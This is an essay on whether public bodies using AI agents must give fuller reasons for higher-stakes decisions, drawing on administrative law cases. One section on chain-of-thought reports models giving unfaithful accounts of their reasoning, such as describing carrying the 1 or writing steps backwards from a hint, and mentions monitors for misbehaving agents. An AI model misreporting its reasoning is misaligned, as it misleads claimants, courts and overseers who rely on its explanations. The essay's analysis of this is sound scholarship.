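# Should Required Transparency of AI Reasoning Scale with the Stakes of Decisions?

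## What would it mean for AI transparency to scale with the stakes?

Administrative law governs how public bodies, such as benefits offices, tax authorities and planning departments, use their powers. One of its standard requirements is the duty to give reasons, which obliges a public body to state the facts, rules and inferences that justify a decision. The duty does not cover everything an official does, and where it does apply, lawyers argue about how much the official has to say. The same argument now arises when an AI system acts for a public body. Should that body have to show more of the system's reasoning when the stakes are higher?

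Public bodies already use AI widely. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses in an inventory last updated in April 2026, and classed 445 of them as "high-impact" (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). In November 2026, the UK's benefits department was testing a model that picks out claims for review, and said that staff would make all the decisions (IBTimes UK, 2026, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*). *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) describes a Nevada plan in which generative AI would also write the reasons for decisions. It would draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents, and a human referee would sign or revise each draft. The state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes.

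### One agency, four actions

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, to check claims each month. The agent can send a claimant a reminder, ask for a missing payslip, stop a monthly payment of $1,200, or refer the claimant for fraud prosecution. What should the agency have to show in each case?

The stakes of a decision are how much it can harm or benefit people, counting severity, reversibility, duration and the number affected. A needless reminder wastes a minute of one person's time, but a reminder with the wrong deadline, sent to 40,000 people, can do much more harm. A payslip request is a small nuisance unless the claimant misses it and the agent then stops their payments. A stopped payment can mean missed rent, and back pay two months later does not undo an eviction. A prosecution can end in a conviction.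 These four actions are fairly easy to rank, but measuring stakes in general is hard.

Hardly anyone would ask for a reasoned decision behind the reminder. Pasquale accepts that some official acts are too simple or too minor to need much explanation, such as a ticket for a red-light offence caught on video or an online application for a fishing licence. But Pasquale still wants a person available to hear appeals in such cases, and thinks they are fairly rare.

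The US Supreme Court decided a real case closely resembling the stopped payment in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City welfare recipients challenged the city's procedure for cutting off their aid. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility first talked to the recipient. If a supervisor agreed that the recipient was ineligible, the city sent a letter with reasons and allowed seven days to ask for a review on paper. Recipients could get a hearing in person only after the money had stopped. The Court held that the hearing had to come first, because an eligible person who loses welfare may lose "the very means by which to live" while waiting for the mistake to be found. It quoted the trial court's view that "the stakes are simply too high for the welfare recipient".

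In his dissent, Justice Black objected that the government would have to keep paying people it owed nothing, and that the ruling didn't show "what tomorrow's balance will be". The second objection applies to any rule that depends on stakes. Somebody has to decide how high the stakes are when $1,200 a month is at issue, and the agency needs to know before its agent acts.

### Four things a rule can vary

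*Goldberg* gave welfare recipients the right to a detailed notice before their benefits were cut off, a chance to speak, and the right to question witnesses. The official deciding the case had to state reasons and point to the evidence, but did not have to write a full opinion or make formal findings. The high stakes affected the timing of the explanation and the recipient's ability to use it to challenge the decision far more than they affected its length.

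So "more transparency" can mean several things, and a rule has to settle each of them.

| | What it means | What a rule must settle for the stopped payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | The condition that makes reasons compulsory | Does every stop require reasons, or only one that lasts longer than a month? |
| Depth | How detailed reasons must be, and how fully they must answer the arguments made | Is "income too high" enough, or must the agency list the deposits it counted and answer the claimant's reply? |
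| Audience | Those entitled to see the reasons | Do they go to the claimant alone, or also to a court, an auditor or the public? |
| Verification | Checking that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the decision | Does anyone test whether the agent would have stopped the payment without those deposits? |

A rule may scale one of these and leave the others fixed. A legislature could require the same three-sentence explanation for requesting a payslip as for stopping a payment, but have inspectors check one request in a thousand and one stopped payment in ten. Only verification would rise with the stakes. Another could require a much longer explanation for stopping a payment, but no checks. Supporters of either rule could say they favour transparency in proportion to the stakes.

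Stakes alone don't determine when an explanation is required, at least in existing law. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) point out that an American judge must explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness, however serious the consequences for the defendant. They find that people generally expect an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, when knowing about an error would be useful, and when there is some reason to suspect one. Weaker grounds for suspicion may be enough when an injury is serious and can be remedied. The suspicion condition is hard to apply to the benefits agent, though, because a claimant who is told only that payment has stopped may have no way of suspecting a particular error until the agency gives its reasons.

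### Three things people call "the AI's reasoning"

A law that told the agency to disclose "the AI's reasoning" would leave it unclear what to hand over.

AI reasoning might mean the chain of thought, the text a language model writes while working towards an answer or action. Reasoning models such as GPT-5 Thinking produce this text before they answer, as OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes. For the stopped payment, the text might list three bank deposits, compare their total with the income limit, and conclude that the claim should end. If the agency saves the text, it becomes part of the contemporaneous record, the material written when the decision was made.

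A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision produced after the decision was made. The letter to the claimant will often be a post-hoc explanation, whether a model or a clerk drafts it.

The computation inside the model underlies both. It consists of the numerical operations that turn the claimant's file into an output. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that models perform billions of these operations for every word they write, and that developers do not understand most of how models work. The company's researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits they found for a prompt of only tens of words, and their method captured a fraction of the model's computation.

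A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. Anthropic's researchers traced how one of its Claude models adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path in the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying the 1. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among its examples of misleading chains of thought, but it seems better evidence about post-hoc explanations, since the model wrote its account after the answer. Chains of thought can also differ from the computation. When given a hint about the answer to a hard calculation, Claude sometimes worked backwards and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

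Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasoning identifies the factors that caused its output. Barez and colleagues require the stated reasoning to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate, but not to transcribe every internal operation. Whether models meet this standard has to be tested by experiment, including in law. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) found in *Cited but Not Consulted* that models often name the right legal authority yet give the same verdict when researchers replace it with an unrelated one.

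Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It depends on the overseer as well as the system. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) gives the example of a perfectly faithful chain of thought in French, which is useless to a monitor that cannot read French. A chain of thought can also be incomplete but still monitorable. A model doing long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, but any monitor that knows this can still follow the work. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that OpenAI should care about faithfulness only insofar as it affects monitorability, partly because complete faithfulness may be impossible to measure.

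That is a sensible priority for a company trying to catch misbehaving agents, but the claimant has a different problem. The agency's security staff may correctly conclude that the agent is not sabotaging anything, while the claimant still gets a letter that attributes the decision to three deposits when it was based on something else.

The agency's explanation need not describe the model's inner workings. Doshi-Velez and colleagues distinguish explaining a decision from describing the mechanism that produced it, just as an official can explain a decision without a map of their nerve signals. People usually want to know which factors mattered, whether changing one would have changed the result, and why two similar cases came out differently. The agency could answer much of this by running the claim again with one deposit removed, but only if it kept the data that the agent used. AI systems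 do not store such data automatically, so someone has to plan for this when the system is built.

### What reasons are for

How much of this the agency should disclose depends on the purpose of disclosure. Suppose the agent stopped the $1,200 because it counted a $900 transfer from the claimant's sister as wages.

To contest the decision, the claimant needs to know that the agency counted the $900, which income rule it applied, and how to object before the rent is due. The claimant would probably miss the mistake in forty pages of chain of thought. In *Goldberg*, the US Supreme Court thought that a letter plus a conversation with a caseworker was probably the best way to inform recipients, and that most of them could not realistically argue their case in writing. For this purpose, a short explanation that the claimant can answer in conversation is more useful than a long one.

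A court needs more to conduct judicial review, in which it examines whether a public body acted lawfully and reasonably. The judge asks whether the agency used the right rule, followed a fair procedure and reached a result that the evidence could support, but does not normally decide afresh whether the claimant deserves the money. If the agency failed any of these tests, the judge usually cancels the decision and sends it back. American courts generally presume that an agency decided correctly unless something suggests otherwise. They look for "a rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", in the words of a leading case. Caputo observes that even when courts look at substance, they often test whether a decision was plausible rather than correct.

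This makes a well-written but false explanation dangerous. Experts quoted in press coverage of the Nevada plan warned that if a referee approved an AI draft without catching an error, a court might be unable to correct it, because it could not substitute its own judgment for the referee's. A reviewing court would therefore want the bank data, the version of the rules and the model, the saved chain of thought, and the name of the official responsible. In *Goldberg*, the Court drew this distinction between audiences, saying that a complete record and a comprehensive opinion would mainly help judicial review and guide future decisions, so the agency did not have to produce them at the hearing before the cut-off.

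Having to give reasons is also supposed to discipline the person who gives them. An official who expects to justify a decision works more slowly and avoids results that would be hard to defend. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) argues that this benefit largely disappears when a machine replaces the official, because it came from pressure on a human mind. This is a strong point about the agent, although writing out steps often does improve a model's answers for other reasons. The argument is weaker for the agency, whose managers still choose the model and decide whether it may stop payments without approval. An audit would discipline them by systematically testing how the system behaves across many cases and counting wrongful stops, which no single claimant's letter can show.

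The remaining purpose is respect. A person who loses an income by official order is owed an explanation, even if no appeal is possible. Pasquale goes further and argues that in many cases a human being has to do the thinking. He cites an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*, in which the judges said that a minister had to consider people's representations personally and could not rely on a summary. On that view, even a perfectly faithful explanation from the agent would be inadequate for a fraud referral if no official had read the file, though the reminder would be unaffected.

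Wasserman Rozen and colleagues add a purpose that serves the agency, which is to make people more willing to accept its authority. They think machine explanations are very good at this and bad at the other purposes, so the claimant might read a fluent letter and drop a justified appeal. Doshi-Velez and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect AI systems to be able to give most of the explanations that the law now requires of people. The two groups are partly judging different things. Finding out whether the $900 changed the result is a technical task that a machine can help with, but making an official feel answerable for the result isn't.

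For the fraud referral, these purposes conflict. The prosecutor needs the whole file immediately, including anything that suggests an innocent mistake. The claimant needs the evidence in time to prepare a defence, but a guilty claimant who sees it on the first day might destroy records. A rule could reasonably require the agency to show the prosecutor far more than it would show anyone about a stopped payment, and to show the claimant less at first.

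## When must an official give reasons at all?

A claimant's loss of $1,200 a month does not by itself oblige the agency to explain its decision. In some countries, an official may refuse to explain even a serious decision unless a statute requires reasons. In others, institutions must give reasons for almost everything they decide. Courts and legislatures have chosen different triggers for this duty, and only some depend on the stakes.

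### England: no general duty, but a growing list of exceptions

English judges developed most of this law through the common law, which they build case by case alongside Parliament's statutes. The leading case is *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex p. Doody* (1993), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Four men were serving life sentences for murder. A life sentence rarely lasted for life. The Home Secretary, a government minister, took confidential advice from the judges and then decided how many years each man had to serve as punishment before anyone considered his release. The men could work out that their terms were 15 years, at most 20 years, 12 years and 11 years, but nobody would tell them why.

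Lord Mustill, with whom the other four judges agreed, accepted that English law imposed no general duty to give reasons, but he found a duty in this case on two grounds. First, fairness required it. The length of the term "immediately becomes the most important thing in the prisoner's life", and other prisoners heard a judge explain their sentences in court, while a murderer's review date arrived "out of thin air". Second, a court could strike down the minister's decision for a legal error, but a prisoner who knew only his crime and his number of years had almost no way to find one. The government replied that the men knew what they had done and could deduce the rest. Lord Mustill rejected this because ministers often chose different terms from the ones the judges recommended, so something the prisoners couldn't see must have made the difference.

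The fairness argument depends heavily on the stakes, but the practical argument would also apply to a much smaller decision, as long as a court could review it and the person affected had no other way to spot a mistake.

Five weeks later, in *R v Higher Education Funding Council, ex parte Institute of Dental Surgery* (1993), the High Court held that a public funding body did not have to give the Institute reasons for a decision that affected large sums of money. The body had rated the research quality of the Institute, a postgraduate college in London, at level 2 on a five-point scale. The rating affected the Institute's government grant directly and its outside funding indirectly. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 6 Notes on key cases* summarises how Mr Justice Sedley distinguished two classes of decision. Officials must routinely give reasons for some decisions because of their nature and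 impact. For the rest, they must give reasons only if something about the particular decision needs explaining, which he called a "trigger factor". He put the rating in the second class and did not find it strange enough to need explaining.

His example of a trigger factor came from an earlier case, *Cunningham*, which Oxford University Press' *Reasons* describes. A board had awarded a prison officer less than half the compensation an employment tribunal would have given, without saying why. The research rating was not obviously odd in this way. It was also a collective judgment, and according to the digest *Regina v Universities Funding Council ex parte Institute of Dental Surgery*, the court thought that writing one set of reasons for a group could be artificial.

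Together, *Doody* and the dental case suggest that English judges consider the kind of interest at risk as well as the size of the loss. Estates Gazette reports a later housing case in which the court said that reasons are due as of right when the law regards the subject matter highly enough. Liberty clearly meets that test, but the dispute in that case, over damp in a small third bedroom, did not. These cases don't settle where a person's only income would rank, though it is surely closer to liberty than to a research grant.

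The trigger-factor route has the same weakness as any rule that requires grounds to suspect an error before an official must give reasons. The Institute had to show that its rating looked aberrant without knowing how the panel had reached it.

*Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017) extended the approach to a decision that affected a whole community. A developer wanted to build 521 homes, a 90-apartment retirement village, and a hotel and conference centre on 155 hectares west of Dover, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Reasons and planners again* (2017). The scheme would damage a protected landscape. The council's planning officers recommended fewer houses, but the elected councillors on its planning committee approved the full number.

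Environmental regulations already required the council to publish its main reasons, and the council admitted it hadn't. The UK Supreme Court therefore didn't need to rule on the common law, but it gave its view because it had heard full argument. It said a council must typically give reasons when it approves a project despite substantial public opposition and against its own officers' advice, and the project departs in a major way from the local plan or another important policy.

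When a committee follows its officers' report, a court can usually assume that it agreed with the report's reasoning, and the public can read the report. A committee that rejects the advice may leave no record of why. The Dover minutes recorded what three supportive councillors thought, but not whether the majority shared their views. So the duty to give reasons arose from high stakes combined with the lack of any other explanation.

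The Court admitted that this left some uncertainty, but thought councils would not find it difficult to recognise which cases need reasons. That may be right for a committee facing its largest application in years, but the Court's approach is less useful to a benefits agency that has to set a rule in advance for thousands of claims a month.

### Canada and Australia disagree

The Supreme Court of Canada tied the duty to give reasons more openly to the stakes in *Baker v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (1999). Mavis Baker, who had Canadian-born children, faced deportation. She asked the government to let her apply for permanent residence from inside Canada on humanitarian grounds. A senior immigration officer refused in a letter that gave no reasons.

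The Court listed five factors that determine how much procedure fairness requires: the nature of the decision, the statute behind it, its importance to the people affected, any expectations the authorities had created, and the agency's own choice of procedure. The more a decision matters to someone's life, the stricter the protections must be. The Court held that some form of written explanation should be required where a decision has important significance for the individual, where a statute gives a right of appeal, or in other circumstances that it left open. Even a minor decision can therefore require reasons if it carries a right of appeal. In *Vavilov* (2019), the same court used the stakes to decide how full the reasons must be.

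Baker's lawyer had asked for an explanation and received the notes of a junior officer who had reviewed her file. The Court accepted these notes as the reasons, so the government had met its duty. The government still lost the case, because the Court found that a reasonable reader of the notes would suspect bias. The junior officer had linked Baker's mental illness, her work as a domestic servant and her number of children, which he emphasised in capital letters, to a conclusion that she would be a burden on the welfare system for life. Baker might never have discovered this reasoning if the government had sent only the senior officer's letter, and a polished explanation written for her afterwards would probably have left it out.

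Australia's highest court, the High Court, had reached the opposite conclusion in *Public Service Board of New South Wales v Osmond* (1986). Osmond, a state employee, had been refused a promotion, and the board that dismissed his appeal would not explain why. The court held that the common law gave him no right to reasons. Groves, Lee and Pittard (2012), in *Reasons for administrative decisions*, quote Chief Justice Gibbs's argument that natural justice, the common law's basic standard of fair procedure, concerns fairness in making a decision. He could not see how something done afterwards would make the decision unfair.

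This treats reasons as a document written after the decision, but the Canadian court accepted that having to write them can improve the decision. Gibbs's practical objections were stronger. He worried that a general duty would burden officials, add cost and delay, and sometimes make officials less candid. The Canadian court answered in *Baker* that accepting informal documents as reasons, such as the junior officer's notes, could meet these objections. That avoids much of the cost but doesn't fully protect candour, since an officer who expects the applicant to read the file may stop writing down what he really thinks.

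Australia has kept its rule. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 200* (2013) explains that the High Court confirmed it in *Wingfoot v Kocak*, holding that any duty to give reasons is "no more and no less" than the statute imposes. *Reconsidering Osmond* argues that natural justice now gives the Court solid grounds to reconsider the rule. In practice, the two countries differ less than their doctrines suggest. Many Australian statutes require reasons, and legislation on judicial review allows an aggrieved party to request them, as the legal journal Hearsay notes. Because the judicial review legislation relies on a request, nobody has to assess the stakes first, and the government doesn't spend money explaining decisions to people who don't want an explanation.

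### Duties that apply whatever the stakes

European Union law is the main counterexample to the idea that the stakes should determine whether officials must give reasons. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides that legal acts "shall state the reasons on which they are based". Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the administration's obligation to give reasons for its decisions part of a right to good administration. The European Commission must give reasons both when it blocks a merger worth billions and when it rejects a small grant application. The treaty duty also covers legislation, which is why EU regulations begin with long lists of numbered recitals.

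A universal duty to give reasons is manageable partly because the reasons for a minor decision can be short, and partly because EU institutions do not administer benefits for millions of claimants. Articles 296 and 41 bind those institutions themselves, so neither would directly require a national agency to explain why it stopped a payment. However, EU courts apply a similar principle to national authorities carrying out EU law.

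The United States has a narrower duty of this kind. Section 555(e) of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, in the National Archives' text, requires a federal agency that denies a written application, petition or other request to include "a brief statement of the grounds for denial". The refusal of a request triggers this duty, with exceptions for denials that repeat an earlier one or are self-explanatory, but not for minor ones. Under section 557(c), the duty depends instead on the type of proceeding. An agency that decides a case after a formal hearing must state its findings, its conclusions and the reasons for them on every material issue.

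Neither provision fits the benefits agent's stopped payment well. The claimant had not asked for anything when the agent acted, and an agency can stop a payment without a formal hearing. The claimant would have to rely on the program's own rules or the Constitution.

### How American courts weigh the stakes

The Constitution forbids the government from taking away life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the US Supreme Court relied on this rule in *Goldberg*. New York already gave reasons, so the dispute was about when the hearing had to take place. Six years later the Court considered whether people on disability benefits were also entitled to a hearing before their payments stopped.

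The US Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerned George Eldridge, who received disability benefits for chronic anxiety and a back condition. In 1972 the state agency sent him a questionnaire and obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatrist. It then sent him a letter saying that he no longer seemed to be disabled, giving its reasons and inviting more evidence. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence. The agency stopped his benefits. He could have had a hearing afterwards, but he sued, arguing that he should have had one before the benefits stopped.

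The Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the safeguard would require.

The Court decided, by six votes to two, that Eldridge was not entitled to a hearing before his benefits stopped. On the first factor, eligibility for disability benefits did not depend on poverty, so a worker who lost them was likely to be less desperate than a welfare recipient, and anyone who won later would receive the missed payments. On the second, most cases depended on medical reports, which doctors can present well in writing. On the third, the Court expected that nearly everyone would demand a hearing if benefits continued until it took place.

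In the full opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the Court was less certain about the facts than this summary implies. It conceded that review was slow and that a wrongful cut-off could cause significant hardship. According to statistics cited to the Court, the median income of a disabled worker's family was $2,836 in 1965, and median savings were $940. The parties also disagreed about the error rate. Appeals had overturned between 3.3% and 58.6% of decisions, depending on the method of counting.

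In *Mathews*, the Court decided against requiring an expensive hearing before benefits stopped, partly because the agency had already given Eldridge its reasons. In its letter, the agency told recipients what it thought and summarised the evidence, so they could direct their reply to the points that mattered. The decision is therefore less hostile to generous procedure than it is sometimes taken to be.

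### The balance in numbers

The Court's three factors can be treated as a cost-benefit test, although the Court did not calculate anything. Reasons are worth giving when the reduction in the error rate, multiplied by the harm of one error, is greater than the cost of giving them. The figures below are invented. A lasting error is a wrong decision that nobody corrects.

| Invented case | Lasting errors without reasons | Lasting errors with reasons | Harm of one error | Value of reasons | Cost of reasons |
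| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped payment, specific letter | 8% | 5% | $3,000 | $90 | $15 |
| Stopped payment, vague letter | 8% | 7.8% | $3,000 | $6 | $15 |
| One reminder | 8% | 5% | $5 | $0.15 | $15 |

The specific letter prevents three lasting errors in every hundred cases. Each error would have cost the claimant $3,000, so the letter is worth $90 on average and costs $15. For a single reminder, the same improvement is worth 15 cents. With these error rates, the agency should give reasons when an error would cost more than $500, because 3% of $500 is $15.

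The vague letter fails the test even though the stakes are just as high, because it helps almost nobody find a mistake. A legislature that considered only the stakes would still require it. The test also depends on figures that agencies rarely know. If an error costs $3,000, giving reasons pays for itself if it prevents one error in 200 cases, an effect that would take a careful study to detect.

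The cost of an explanation matters as much as the harm. If software could write an equally useful explanation for ten cents, the reminder would warrant one too. Sending the reminder in bulk has a similar effect. Suppose the agency sets one deadline for 40,000 people and can explain how it did so in a single note that costs $15 to write. Across all those people, the same three-point reduction in risk is worth $6,000. If each message were judged separately, the agent would never have to explain its reminders, even though the deadline behind them plainly needs explaining.

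### What the arithmetic leaves out

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that the *Mathews* test reduces due process to a calculation of social benefit and neglects individual dignity. In *Doody*, Lord Mustill acknowledged the prisoners' "obvious human desire to be told the reason", but he based the duty to give reasons on fairness and the need for review. An explanation that never leads to a successful appeal has a value of zero in the table, but few people who had lost an income would consider it worthless.

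Legality raises a separate problem because officials have only the powers that the law gives them. A $5 charge that the law doesn't authorize is unlawful, however small the sum. In *Dover*, the UK Supreme Court connected reasons with the principle that justice should be seen to be done. Administrative Law Matters' *Administrative Law Values IV* describes this concern for the rule of law as being in tension with good administration, which has to take account of cost.

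Defenders of the test could add a figure for dignity, but that figure would decide the result. If an explanation costs $15, every reminder needs one when respect is worth $20 a case, and none does when it is worth $10. A better reply is that the money for explanations may come from people the program could otherwise help, who have dignity too. The *Mathews* Court warned that the cost of protecting undeserving recipients may "come out of the pockets of the deserving". It also said that cost alone should not settle the matter, so the test was never meant to be purely financial.

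Dignity and legality do not require the same effort for every official act, either. A brief statement of grounds, or a right to ask for one, largely satisfies both. The arithmetic is more useful for deciding what to spend beyond that minimum than for deciding whether someone who loses an entitlement gets any explanation. The minimum should also cover some decisions that involve little money, because a finding that a claimant lied about $40 may do more damage than a finding that they were overpaid $400 through an honest mistake.

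### Why juries do not explain themselves

High stakes alone don't create a duty to give reasons. A criminal jury can send someone to prison for life without explaining its verdict. This is partly because of the difficulty the court saw in the dental case. Twelve jurors may agree that a defendant is guilty while relying on different evidence, so a single statement of reasons could misrepresent most of them. Secrecy also protects jurors from pressure and retaliation, and lets them change their minds during deliberations.

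A jury trial protects the defendant in other ways. The defendant hears the evidence in public, can question witnesses, and knows what the judge told the jury about the law. An appeal court can review those directions and consider whether the evidence was sufficient. In *Taxquet v Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that juries need not give reasons, but held that a defendant must still be able to understand the verdict. Belgium lost because the trial court had asked the jury questions too vague to show why it convicted Taxquet.

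A grave decision may also need no reasons when the official had no choice to make. In *Doody*, Lord Mustill called the judge's task in sentencing a murderer "entirely mechanical", since the law allowed only a life sentence. Reasons became necessary later, when a minister chose the number of years. A benefits agency has little to explain when a payment ends on a date fixed in the original award, but much more when its agent has decided that a bank transfer was wages.

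So high stakes are not sufficient to trigger a duty to give reasons, and EU law shows that they are not necessary. But they are a strong argument for some protection against error and abuse, and reasons are often the easiest protection to provide. An agency that wanted its AI agent to be exempt from giving reasons, as juries are, would have to offer protections comparable to those of a trial. An agent that stops a payment after reading bank records in private, with no hearing and no questions from the claimant, lacks such protections.

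## Must reasons be fuller when more is at stake?

An agency can often satisfy a duty to give reasons with one sentence, such as "Your income is over the limit." For a small adjustment, that may be all anyone needs. Courts disagree about whether someone who loses $1,200 a month is entitled to more.

### Canada: reasons must reflect the stakes

Alexander Vavilov, born in Toronto in 1994, believed he was a Canadian citizen. He did not know his parents were working for Russia's foreign intelligence service under assumed names. In 2014, after they were exposed, an official cancelled his certificate of citizenship. Canada gives citizenship to nearly everyone born there, except the children of diplomats and of any "other representative or employee in Canada of a foreign government". The official thought this exception covered spies. In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held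 that her reading was unreasonable because the exception applied only to parents with diplomatic privileges and immunities.

The Court also restated how Canadian judges review officials' decisions. Judges normally apply reasonableness review, in which they ask whether the decision and the reasons for it are reasonable, not whether they would have decided the same way. How a decision affects the individual partly determines what the official must explain. When the effect is severe, "the reasons provided to that individual must reflect the stakes". If the consequences are particularly harsh, the official must explain why the decision best reflects what the legislature intended. The Court mentioned threats to life, liberty, dignity and livelihood. A claimant's loss of their only income would be a threat to livelihood.

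Its justification was that many officials hold extraordinary power over ordinary people, including the most vulnerable, and so have a greater responsibility to show that they considered the consequences of their decisions and that the facts and the law justify those consequences. A decision may be unreasonable because the official failed to address how harsh its result would be.

### Mason: the arguments the tribunal ignored

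Earl Mason, a foreign national in Canada, fired a gun during an argument in a bar. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, but delay ended the case before a verdict. Officials then tried to remove him under a law that excludes people on "security grounds", which include violence that might endanger people in Canada. Nobody alleged that he threatened national security, so the parties disputed whether the law covered him.

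The Immigration Appeal Division, a tribunal, decided that it did, in reasons at least 38 paragraphs long. It reasoned that "security" alone probably meant something wider than "the security of Canada", because Parliament had used the longer phrase elsewhere in the statute. It also cited a dictionary definition of security as a secure condition or feeling. It acknowledged that the neighbouring grounds all concerned national security, but did not think this decisive.

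In *Mason v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that these were recognised ways to interpret a statute. But deportation can separate people from their families permanently, and the Court said the reasons had to reflect that. It found that the tribunal had not answered several points in Mason's written submissions:

- People excluded for a criminal conviction could ask for relief on humanitarian grounds, but Mason, who had no conviction, could ask only on grounds of national interest.
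- When people facing removal asked for protection, the government considered danger to the public in criminal cases, but danger to the security of Canada in security cases. This suggested that Parliament had meant the two categories to be different.
- The tribunal's reading would cover bar fights and schoolyard fights.
- It would also let officials exclude young offenders whom Parliament had mostly exempted.

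The tribunal had also overlooked the Refugee Convention, which restricts when a country may return refugees to persecution. Mason had not raised the Convention and wasn't a refugee claimant, but the immigration statute required the tribunal to interpret its provisions consistently with Canada's human rights obligations.

The Federal Court of Appeal was willing to assume that the tribunal had implicitly considered Mason's points, because the rest of its reasoning was good. The Supreme Court disagreed, because reasons are the main way a tribunal shows that it listened, and a court may not supply a justification that the tribunal never gave. Together, the omissions made the decision unreasonable.

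*Mason* is only partial evidence that reasons must be fuller when more is at stake. The Court began with the severity of deportation, but it rejected the tribunal's decision largely because the tribunal had ignored central arguments and a binding legal rule.

### Pepa: five years away from her family

Dorinela Pepa came to Canada with a permanent resident visa as her father's dependent child. On arrival she told an immigration officer that she had recently married, which led to a hearing on whether she could stay. Her visa expired before the hearing began. The Immigration and Refugee Board ordered her removal and barred her for five years from Canada, where her family now lived. The law allows a foreign national "who holds a permanent resident visa" to appeal. The appeal tribunal decided that she no longer held one and refused to hear her case.

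The tribunal relied mainly on precedents. As Paul Daly explains in *A Pepa Talk on Reasonableness Review and Remedies* (Administrative Law Matters), one interpreted an older provision, and several tribunal decisions had simply followed that case. Another concerned a visa that the government had revoked, not one that had expired. The tribunal did not explain why these cases settled Pepa's, and barely considered the wording and purpose of the current law. On the tribunal's reading, a person could lose the right to appeal before there was any order to appeal, just because the hearing came late.

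In *Pepa v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025), seven of the nine Supreme Court judges found the tribunal's decision unreasonable. The law firm Torys, in *Don't just do it—justify it!* (2025), says the tribunal failed to justify its use of the precedents, its interpretation of the statute, and the effect on Pepa, who faced at least five years away from her family. Justice Martin wrote for the majority that the stakes were lower than in criminal law but still severe, and that the tribunal should have shown it had considered whether Parliament intended such a harsh result. The two dissenters thought the precedents were still useful and stressed that non-citizens have no unqualified right to remain in Canada.

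The decision might well have failed because of the unexplained precedents alone, even if the consequences had not been harsh. A cleaner test of whether severity matters would be a case in which the law was clear and the tribunal had answered every argument, but the result was still devastating. It is harder to say what the reasons would lack in that case.

### England: one rule for planning and another for asylum

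English planning law rejects the Canadian principle. *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004), a House of Lords case, concerned a 62-year-old Romany woman who had lived since 1985 in a mobile home on her own land. She had no planning permission, and the land was in the Green Belt, an area of protected countryside. In 2002 a planning inspector granted permission for as long as she needed the home. He explained in a few paragraphs that her status as a Gypsy, her serious illnesses and the lack of another site justified an exception to the usual policy.

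The Court of Appeal cancelled the permission, partly because it thought that overriding an established policy required "a much fuller analysis". The House of Lords restored it. Lord Brown cited an earlier case in which Lord Bridge had emphatically rejected the idea that the standard of reasons depends on the importance of the matter. Lord Brown said the detail required depends "entirely on the nature of the issues falling for decision". The inspector could be brief, as long as he stated his conclusions on the main disputed issues clearly enough for the parties to understand them. Anyone challenging the reasons also had to show that a gap in them had caused substantial prejudice, for example by leaving a developer unable to judge whether a different scheme might succeed.

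The case had high stakes for Mrs Porter, but the council, not she, wanted fuller reasons. She could have lost the home under a rule requiring longer reasons in every important case. The principle in *Vavilov* is less likely to have this effect, because it concerns reasons owed to the person a decision harms.

English courts do consider the stakes in asylum cases. In *Bugdaycay* (1987), the House of Lords said that a decision that may put someone's life at risk calls for "the most anxious scrutiny". The Court of Appeal's *YH v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2010) concerned new asylum claims made after an earlier one had failed. Lord Justice Carnwath explained that an official's reasoning must show proper consideration of every factor that might help the applicant. This is much more demanding than the planning rule, which lets an inspector concentrate on the main issues.

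But many asylum decisions fail on simpler grounds. Solicitors Journal's *AM and another v Secretary of State for the Home Department* reports a 2026 appeal by an Iraqi Kurdish mother and daughter. The mother feared that a cousin would attack her in the name of family honour if she returned to Iraq. The Court of Appeal allowed the appeal because the tribunal had not made adequate findings on the core of this claim. Such a gap would probably invalidate a decision under the planning rule too.

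### The United States: a rational link, and more for some changes

American courts do not formally require more reasoning from agencies as the stakes rise. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court reviewed a federal agency's decision to drop a rule that required airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The government had once estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The agency dropped the rule because manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts that passengers could easily detach. Even if this justified dropping the belts, the agency still had no reason to give up on airbags, and it had not considered requiring airbags alone. The Court therefore found that the agency had not rationally connected the facts with its choice, a test that would also apply to a rule with much lower stakes.

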